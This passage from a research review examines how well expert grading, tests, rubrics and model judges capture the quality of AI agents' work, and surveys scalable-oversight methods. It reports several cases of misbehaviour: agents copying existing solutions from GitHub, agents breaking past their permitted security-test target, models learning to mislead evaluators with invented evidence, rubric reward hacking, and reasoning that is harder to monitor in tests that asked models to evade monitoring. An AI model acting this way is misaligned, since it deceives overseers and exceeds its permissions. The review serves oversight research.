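Collins and Thorne attributed models' progress on a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle to new text rather than better reasoning. If models generally improve in this way, they should still fail on a truly new problem. In April 2025 they tested this with another version of the puzzle. In the original, one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks box A, the host opens box C to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to box B. Switching wins the car two times out of three.

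The new version of the Monty Hall problem takes place after an apocalypse. All 20 models in the panel recommended switching boxes. All ten people whose answers were counted considered that a survivor might prefer a goat to a car, because a goat gives milk and needs no petrol. Someone who wants a goat should keep box A, which has a two-thirds chance of containing one.

The comparison was not quite fair. Fourteen people replied, and Collins and Thorne excluded four, including two who answered only yes or no, without mentioning goats. They also explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people before asking about the apocalypse. Anyone who hears a puzzle twice, with one change the second time, will suspect that the change matters, and the models got no such hint. The models also date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

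Collins and Thorne expected newer models to solve the puzzle within a year or two, because people would have discussed it by then. This makes their explanation hard to refute, since they can credit any later success to new text or manual corrections. A test has to use problems whose solutions nobody had written down. In one small case they report, Collins invented a version in which the goats leave droppings on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. They admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

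The new proofs in OpenAI's mathematics papers are a much stronger case. Collins and Thorne had written that models might match PhD students at searching the literature but not at original thought, and that claim no longer holds in mathematics.

Collins and Thorne make one exception, for what they call "hypernormal" science, in which researchers agree so completely on assumptions and methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They expect machines to contribute there. Mathematics has fixed rules of proof, so they could call it hypernormal. But those rules determine whether a proof is valid, not how to find one, and mathematicians had failed to find these proofs under the same rules. If hypernormal science includes every field in which answers can be checked, the exception is much larger than they suggest.

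The mathematics results don't show whether agents can judge whom to take seriously. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. A physicist deciding whether to spend a month on a surprising paper has no such check, and neither does a banker deciding whether to trust a client's forecast. One could test agents on this by giving them newly posted papers, some sound and some from the fringe, and comparing their choices with those of specialists. The agents would have to choose before the specialists published any reactions that the agents could look up.

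## Blind expert grading of agents' professional work

A more direct way to find out whether an agent can do a job is to give it real tasks and ask practitioners to judge the results, ideally without knowing whether an agent or a person did the work. Since 2025, researchers have tried this in dozens of occupations. In software, they have also compared practitioners' judgments with the results of the automatic tests usually used to score agents.

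### Tasks from real jobs

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including software developers, estate agents and concierges. Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Each task takes a professional about seven hours and comes with the practitioner's finished version. Other practitioners in the same occupation then read the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, taking over an hour for each comparison.

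The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and game development. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of them from freelancers, who supplied the brief, the input files and their finished work. Half the projects had taken more than 11 hours to complete. Three graders judge each agent's attempt, usually in about 11 minutes, and the majority decides.

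Mazeika and colleagues first tried writing a detailed rubric for each project. They found that an agent's work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they switched to an overall judgment.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the tasks | Experienced practitioners | Mostly freelancers, from past projects |
| Who graded | Others in the same occupation | Trained graders and subject experts |
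| What counted as success | Work at least as good as the practitioner's | Work that meets the brief as well as the freelancer's and that "a reasonable client" would accept |
| Blind grading | Yes, apart from giveaways in style | No, graders knew which version was the freelancer's |
| Agreement between graders | 71% | 94.4% |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

These launch results are out of date. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons and Claude Opus 4.7 won or tied 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The score tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, no longer include GDPval. The agents that scored 2.5% or less on the Remote Labor Index are more than a year old, so their scores are little evidence about current agents.

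Many of the early failures on the Remote Labor Index did not involve tacit standards. About 18% of the agents' deliverables contained corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes, an error a script could have caught. Graders also found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, a category more likely to include faults that a rubric would miss.

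Work that loses a comparison in GDPval may still be good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues had a second group of experts rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a person's. The experts considered 29% of it bad or catastrophic, including 3% that was catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. They preferred 23% of it to the person's work, and found the rest acceptable but weaker. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly 18% of all its work was unfit for use, including about 2% that was catastrophic. An overseer needs these numbers as well as the win rate, because clients may be less willing to forgive a dangerous report than a dull one.

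### What agreement between graders means

Graders on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is close to what chance would produce, because they rejected nearly every project. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents improve. When graders compared two agents' work and could choose either one or a draw, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

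In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that two expert graders agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Suppose most of the profession would prefer one of two pieces of work, and each expert shares that preference 82% of the time. Two experts would then agree about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²), close to the measured rate. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, but under this simple model a single expert departs from the profession's view nearly one time in five, and a majority of three experts would match it 91% of the time. GDPval used three graders for each deliverable, and an overseer might do the same for difficult cases.

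### Code that passes the tests

In software, researchers can directly compare an explicit metric with practitioners' acceptance. Developers usually grade coding agents by running tests, but in an open-source project, the maintainers decide whether to merge a contributor's proposed change, or pull request, into the main code.

*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a small first comparison of test results with human review. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and its code passed the original contributors' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to merge.

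Four of the 15 had passed every test. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, three had inadequate documentation, and three had formatting or similar errors. The staff estimated that fixing one of these four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time people had needed for a whole task. A project can write down most of the criteria behind these objections, and a program can check formatting. The reviewers' judgments therefore differed from the test results largely because nobody had included these criteria in the score.

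The reviewers in that comparison were METR's own staff. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that agents wrote for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores code with tests. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had already merged. They knew that people had written some of the patches but not which ones.

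The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, rejecting about 15 that their projects had previously merged. METR treated these rejections as noise in the maintainers' decisions and adjusted for it by dividing each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%.

METR's averages imply that about 58 of every 100 agent patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23, or 40% of those that passed. Maintainers would have merged 68% of the human patches. The adjustment raises the agents' 40% to about 58%. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing patches did not meet the maintainers' standard. The result was similar under a more lenient criterion, whether a patch was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

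Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

- The code was of poor quality, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.
- It broke something else in the project.
- It did not properly fix the issue.

The last two reasons suggest the tests were too weak, and better tests could catch many such errors. Complaints about quality are more likely to involve judgments that are hard to write down, though METR did not separate such judgments from breaches of written standards. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional patches failed on quality, so its acceptance rate hardly rose. The next Claude model in the study improved mainly on quality.

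METR also estimated each model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

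These estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few very short or very long tasks. METR considers the large difference between the two columns reliable, but not any difference in how fast their values grow.

The adjustment for noise is also uncertain. With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may have recognised code that was already in their project, which would favour the human patches. The agents had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise a patch after feedback. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and suggests that better instructions might solve many of the problems.

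Code that needs fixing can still save time. In early 2025, METR found that AI slowed experienced developers down, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that AI now speeds them up. The true gain is probably larger than measured, because some developers declined to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that contributors write tests to check their own change, so a different solution that works may fail them. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked.

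Another approach is to write down what maintainers would accept. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the AI company Cognition recruited more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects to develop the criteria for a benchmark called FrontierCode. In June 2026 the best model scored 13.4% on its hardest tasks. OpenAI reports that by September GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on the main set of a revised version, though the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty. FrontierCode probably measures what maintainers would accept better than ordinary tests do, but its criteria are still an explicit metric. To find out how much they leave out, someone would have to show high-scoring code to maintainers, as METR did.

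### Model judges in place of experts

Expert review uses up much of the time that agents save. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time a task takes when an expert tries an agent first as

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the agent's working time, R is the expert's reviewing time, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the expert would need to do the task. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts. Once they had reviewed its work and redone the 61% that fell short, they were only 1.12 times as fast as without it. These figures imply that a review takes about 27% as long as the task. At that rate, even an agent that never failed would make experts only three and a half times as fast, which gives companies a strong reason to let a model do the reviewing.

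OpenAI's GPT-5-based judge for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. On the simple model above, the judge would match the profession's preference about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for one expert. The judge agreed less with experts on work by the more capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that models often favour their own answers. Experts also agreed with each other more about the work of weak models, which was easier to tell from a person's. Agreement measured on poor work may therefore overstate how well a judge will do with good work.

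OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks in its public set because the automated judge could not grade them reliably. The judge had no internet access, could run only Python code, processed sounds other than speech poorly and displayed some fonts incorrectly. Better tools could fix most of these problems, but until then the judge might approve a presentation based on pages that look different from what the client will see.

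*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a different model judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to estimate the economic value of agents' work on GDPval tasks. As a check, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of two other models, and each pair of models agreed 72% to 77% of the time. But the models may share a bias, so this check can't replace a comparison with experts.

People agree more often about single criteria than about whole pieces of work. The two bankers in the study by Dücker and colleagues agreed on 92.1% of the criteria in their rubrics, while graders in GDPval agreed 71% of the time about whole deliverables. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, two bankers can easily agree that a presentation includes a five-year forecast but disagree about whether the presentation is any good. A model judge that scores each criterion accurately could therefore still miss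 what makes an expert reject the work.

### Conventions that an agent does not know it lacks

GDPval's tasks give an agent nearly everything it needs, and graders considered 89% of them well specified. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length by removing details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

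The context may also be missing from every document the agent can read. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to write a function to set up a document search system. The project had two unwritten conventions. The system put each search query into a standard template before comparing it with the documents, so the new code had to put the documents into the same template. The function also had to register its language model in a shared directory, because other parts of the program looked for it there and would otherwise silently use a different model.

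The agent followed neither convention. Its code ran without an error message but failed every test. Jiang and colleagues found no sign in the record of its work that the agent had searched for either convention or suspected that it was missing something. A new employee might have made the same mistakes, but could have learned the conventions from coworkers.

Their system, PRAXIS, has the agent practise on the project's existing functions. The researchers hide a function's code, the agent rewrites it, and a program compares the results of the two versions. The agent turns the differences into short notes, and the system automatically shows it the relevant notes whenever it later opens related code.

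With PRAXIS, the agent solved 42 of the benchmark's 131 tasks (32%), compared with 25 (19%) without it. The best competing method solved 36, so PRAXIS's lead is small. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, PRAXIS raised the number of tasks solved from 21 to 56.

Jiang and colleagues call these conventions tacit knowledge, though in Collins's terms they are relational, since PRAXIS puts them into words. Two engineers sorted 75 of the notes and found that about a third were business rules, while most of the others described how to use parts of the code or handle errors. The experiment relied on tests that exposed the mistakes. Without such tests, a reviewer would have to know the conventions to notice that the agent had broken them, and could not count on the agent to ask about them.

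Newer agents may ask clarifying questions more often. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks targeted questions when missing information could change the result. That should help with ambiguous requests, but an agent can only ask about a convention if it suspects one exists.

### What graders do not see

Blind grading does not prevent presentation from influencing the verdict. The Decoder (2025) notes that agents could score points in GDPval with neat formatting and strong visuals even when the content was no better, an advantage that disappeared in plain text. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on spreadsheets, PDFs and presentations, while GPT-5 did best on plain text and was more accurate. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, especially the layout, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain is real, because clients care about layout. An overseer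 could measure how much the grades depend on appearance by giving a second group of graders the same content in plain text. A similar comparison with shortened versions would show whether length also affects the grades.

The grading may not have been fully blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. If a grader likes or distrusts AI, such clues could have influenced their grades.

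A bigger limitation is the work that the benchmarks leave out. GDPval excludes tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve dealing with a client or working in a team. Neither covers a solicitor breaking bad news to a client, or a consultant realising in a meeting that the client has asked for the wrong report. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that models seemed weaker in occupations that depend on relationships and on reading between the lines. A score of 85% on GDPval is strong evidence about an agent's ability to do well-defined tasks, but much weaker evidence about its ability to work out what the task should be.

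Graders who see only the finished work can also miss how the agent produced it, as with the agent that used one fly to represent the group. In 2025, METR checked how an agent had worked and found that in several runs it had copied the original contributor's solution from GitHub, where the project was hosted. METR excluded those runs, but a blind reviewer would have had good reason to approve the code, since the project had already merged it.

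### Scoring how the agent worked

Some evaluations now score an agent's conduct separately from its results. OpenAI created one after agents in one of its security tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation used very hard or impossible tasks to measure whether an agent would go beyond the target it had permission to attack, which a score based only on getting the answer could have rewarded. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the permitted target in 48% of cases when running without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

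This kind of scoring works best when someone can state the boundary in advance. The customer-service runs that Cao and colleagues re-examined also met this condition, because the companies had written policies to check against. If the standard for a good procedure is unwritten, practitioners have to read the record themselves.

Simple measures of the process, such as the number of turns an agent takes, are easier to collect than expert grades but harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra may have worked more efficiently, or it may have checked its work less. An overseer would have to look at what it did in those turns to tell which.

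The record of an agent's reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. A log of the files an agent opened and the commands it ran doesn't depend on the agent's own account, so it is more reliable evidence of whether the agent copied a solution or skipped a calculation.

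A company could test whether reading such logs is worth the expense by having experts judge a sample of finished work, then judge it again after reading the logs. If the experts seldom change their minds, checking the output may be enough for that type of task. If they often withdraw their approval, the company has a reason to pay them to review the process too.

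## Experiments in which systems are optimised for a stated measure

Expert grading measures the gap between an explicit metric and the quality of the work at one moment. That gap usually widens when a developer selects or trains agents for a high score. Since 2022, researchers have measured this effect in experiments and tested ways to help an overseer notice it.

### Choosing the highest scorers

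Suppose a bank scores client presentations with a rubric, and scores and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, a presentation's expected quality is 0.6 times its score. A presentation that scores 2 standard deviations above average therefore has an expected quality 1.2 standard deviations above average, though about 7% of presentations with that score are of below-average quality.

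A very high score usually means that the work is good and also has other features that raise the score, such as tidy headings. In this example, the score equals 0.6 × quality + 0.8 × other features. A presentation that scores 2 is on average 1.2 above the mean in quality and 1.6 above the mean in the other features, so choosing by score selects more strongly for the other features than for quality.

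Stronger selection widens the gap between score and quality. If an agent writes 27 presentations and the bank keeps the one with the highest score, that presentation will score about 2 on average, and its expected quality will be 1.2. If the agent writes 1,000, the best score will be about 3.2 and the expected quality 1.9. The bank gets a better presentation, but the score now overstates its quality by 1.3 instead of 0.8. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that expected quality keeps rising with the score when the metric is quality plus random noise of this kind.

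### When more optimisation makes the work worse

Quality can fall if optimisation produces work unlike any in the data used to measure the correlation. Suppose the bank's own staff write presentations of 10 to 30 slides, and the longer ones tend to be better because they are more thorough. A score that adds a point for every relevant fact will track quality fairly well. An agent trained on that score may produce 90 slides, which no client would read. The correlation of 0.6 came from presentations of normal length, so it does not apply to a presentation this long.

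Gao and colleagues measured such a fall. Asking people to judge the output at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised a language model for a proxy's score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. The gold scores followed these curves:

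- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. It would return to its starting value at d = 4, which would take about 24 million responses. Picking from a few drafts is therefore fairly safe in this example. Reinforcement learning can move the outputs much further because it changes the model itself.

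Larger proxies and more labels both led to better scores from the gold-standard model, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. The main limitation is that the gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment shows what happens when a small model approximates a larger one, and experts may judge differently from either model.

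*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall with training methods that don't use a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the results. A bank therefore cannot use their curves to work out how many of its bankers' verdicts it needs to collect before it can safely train an agent on them.

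### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models with rewards designed to imitate human approval, then asked people to judge the models' answers. They used tasks with known answers so they could tell when the people were wrong.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. The 35 evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes, so they could not read all of it. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators relied on a few simple tests.

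| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built from general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but correctness barely improved. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence, and wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead,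 accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of ordinary training, but a later re-examination of their code casts doubt on that. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward models never saw the passages. Under these conditions, a model could learn to sound right without learning to be right.

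Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages and switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. Training on the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluations, so people might still accept more of the remaining wrong answers. In the programming task, the software had shortened about a third of the problems, and a tight limit on output may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

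The original result is therefore poor evidence about well-run training, but it shows what can happen when a grader lacks the information to judge the work. A bank would create similar conditions if it trained an agent on the approval of managers who never open the source documents. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that approval rose while honesty fell. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but in a test about products for sale the model more often used empty rhetoric, vague wording, selective truths and unverified claims.

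### Medical answers trained on rubrics

A rubric rewards stated qualities rather than a general impression, but a model trained on one may still earn rewards it doesn't deserve. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, with a model judge applying a separate rubric to each question. To find undeserved rewards, they looked every 25 training steps at the criteria the judge had newly marked as met, and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that three stronger models all rejected.

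With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required content or covered a related topic. Using a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, removed most of this problem. The share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

Training with the stronger judge did not fix a problem with the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three strong models to compare answers from before and after this training. The three models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when they were given the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual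 correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could become bloated or misleading. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent this. No doctor compared the complete answers either, so the experiment shows that two ways of using model judges conflict, but not which answers doctors would prefer.

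In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what such rubrics miss by inserting a single error into an otherwise unchanged medical answer and scoring both versions. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, assessed a sample of 117 pairs. In 80% of reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet on each of three medical benchmarks, the most common result was the same score for both versions.

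On HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, the chance of ranking the original above the faulty version was 0.599, counting ties as half, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The rubrics were especially poor at detecting wrong doses, even though the clinicians agreed that these could change treatment. A correct dose isn't tacit, but rubric writers can't list every wrong dose that an answer might mention. Searching for evidence for each claim caught about 78% of the errors in a sample of tied pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of the flagged claims may have been real mistakes, since nobody had verified the originals.

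These weaknesses complicate the good results in medicine. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training on rubrics improved scores on HealthBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond improvement is stronger evidence of a real gain, because that test's answer key does not depend on a rubric. A higher HealthBench score means that a model meets more of the criteria that physicians thought to include, which is weak evidence that it makes fewer dangerous mistakes. The criteria can also be badly written. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a model judge flagged 65% of the criteria in a professional version of HealthBench as misaligned or too rigid.

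### Research plans, fiction and papers

Experts have judged the results of rubric training more directly in research planning. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used a model to extract research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for a good plan for each goal. They then trained a second model to write plans. A frozen copy of this second model graded the plans, and only the grader saw the criteria.

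Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared the plans the model wrote for 100 goals before and after training. Three experts judged each pair of plans, with 45 minutes each. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and the plans' average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. This is good evidence of a real gain, though nobody carried out the plans to see if they worked.

The experts preferred the trained model's plans for soundness 72.5% of the time, but for feasibility only 36.4%, because the plans had become needlessly complicated. During training, the grader's scores had indicated that the plans were becoming more efficient in cost and effort. A stronger model's assessments had indicated the opposite, and the experts' verdict on feasibility supports those assessments. An overseer who looked only at the training scores would have believed the plans were becoming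 more efficient when experts found them less feasible.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to write fiction against a fixed rubric pushed the reward close to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve, as judged by GPT-5.2. In a revised procedure, the model compared its stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, and the researchers added a new criterion every 100 training steps. The newest criterion always carried half the weight, and the others shared the rest equally. The model therefore had less time to exploit any one criterion before the weights changed.

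The stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps of training with this method, and human evaluators preferred them to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The criteria were all written down, so how a developer uses a rubric can matter as well as its content.

Li, Jin and colleagues (*Aligning Autoresearch*, 2026) suspected that the usual rubrics rewarded the wrong kind of writing. They removed one section from a good academic paper, had a model write a replacement and asked model judges to compare it with the original. Without a rubric, the judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the models. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped generate, the judges scored the model's version higher every time. The rubrics listed the paper's claims and results, so they rewarded a section that summarised the whole paper and penalised authors for sensibly leaving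 things out.

The researchers then had a model revise the instructions for generating rubrics until human-written sections scored higher than generated ones. The new rubrics rewarded selective content, concision and attention to the section's own purpose. This is a promising approach to tacit standards because the experts only had to write well, not explain how. However, it assumes that the human text is better. A rubric could also separate the two by picking up superficial signs of human authorship, although the model had instructions to avoid them.

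In a blind comparison, sections written by a model trained on these rubrics beat those written by the same model before training by 16 to 2. In a similar test of story continuations, the trained model won 19 to 1. The researchers judged both tests. In the first, they judged sections of their own papers, which they knew well, but they also had a stake in the result. Both tests compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so neither shows that it writes as well as an expert.

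Rubric training can therefore produce work that people prefer, even where quality is hard to define. The evidence that it does harm comes mostly from stronger models judging in place of experts, and these models agree with experts only imperfectly. Goel and colleagues' feasibility result is an exception, because experts themselves noticed the decline.

### Keeping some criteria out of training

An overseer can hold back some criteria from training to check whether an agent has learned more than the criteria it was trained on. Suppose a bank has 20 criteria for presentations and trains an agent on 15 of them. If the agent also improves on the other five, it has probably learned something general. If it improves only on the 15, it may have learned just to satisfy those.

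Li and colleagues ran a version of this test. They trained their model on two successive rubrics and kept a third for evaluation, which they had designed to find remaining differences between the trained model's writing and the human originals. On a scale where the human sections score 10, the model rose from 8.1 to 11.3 on the first rubric, but only from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third, slightly below the human sections. The gain on the third rubric is more credible because the model was not trained on it.

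Two other papers use related checks. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trains models on one set of medical criteria and tests them on rubrics that physicians wrote. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) withholds randomly selected criteria during training so that a model can't rely on any one being scored. It measures success with a stronger model judge, which the paper acknowledges "is not ground truth".

These methods can reveal that an agent has fitted the list too closely, but somebody still had to write down the withheld criteria. If nobody can state what makes a letter considerate, all 20 criteria will omit it, including the five held back. Li and colleagues came closest to capturing a tacit standard because they derived their rubrics from examples of expert writing, but they still don't know how much of the experts' standard the third rubric missed.

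### Asking experts to grade a fresh sample

Experts can apply a tacit standard directly, so the bank could periodically ask bankers to compare presentations from before and after further training, without telling them which is which. If the rubric score keeps rising but the bankers stop preferring the newer work, the bank should stop training or change the rubric. Goel and colleagues used a stronger model for this kind of check and chose the version from step 100, shortly before the stronger model's scores began to diverge from the training grader's. They consulted human experts only once, at the end, because of the cost. Their panel of models agreed only modestly with the experts on individual plans, so it could not fully replace them.

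Small samples can mislead. If bankers prefer the newer work in 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the result is barely distinguishable from an even split. Halving the margin would take 400 comparisons, or 300 hours at 45 minutes each. The bank could save time by checking only when the score has risen a lot. It should keep these verdicts out of the training data, since an agent trained on them could learn to please the bankers just as it learned to satisfy the rubric.

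Researchers have optimised systems for stated measures in tasks whose success criteria are at least partly tacit, such as writing research plans and fiction. Because the measure is applied to the finished work, shortcuts the agent took to produce it can go undetected.

Some work is too broad for any one expert to judge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes collecting partial verdicts from several specialists, each of whom may only be able to rule out a wrong answer. A heart specialist might be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is. With enough of these verdicts, researchers can estimate how often a system is right. The method needs a set of possible answers that includes a correct one, so it would not help in judging the tone of a letter.

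### Critiques and debate

A model can also help an overseer by pointing out faults. Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. McAleese and colleagues (2024) did the same for code. Their model caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist. People had inserted many of the bugs on purpose, so the researchers knew about those in advance.

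Wen and colleagues pointed out that most research on such assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Critiques are also harder to check when the standard is tacit. A manager can check a critic's claim that two revenue figures disagree by looking them up, but a manager who can't recognise callousness has no way to check a claim that a letter is callous. An experienced solicitor could still benefit, because the critique might draw attention to a sentence they had skimmed.

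In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported 88% after debates between models, compared with 60% for people who had only the question.

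Both experiments used reading questions with an answer key. The judges could not read the story, but the debaters could quote it, and the software marked which quotations were genuine. Two models debating whether a presentation suits a client would have no such text to quote from, and the better debater might win whichever side it took. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled how an overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in ability between it and the system it oversees. They tested the model on debate and three other games. Each game has a winner, so these experiments also had an explicit success criterion.

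*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead has a person accept a single model's answer only if it passes a series of checks. If a false answer has a 20% chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, it has a 0.8% chance of passing three. This guarantee depends on knowing the 20% figure and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. The bank could estimate both for a presentation's arithmetic by planting errors, but to estimate them for its persuasiveness, the bank would first need to know which presentations were really unpersuasive.

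### Non-experts who supervise while experts check

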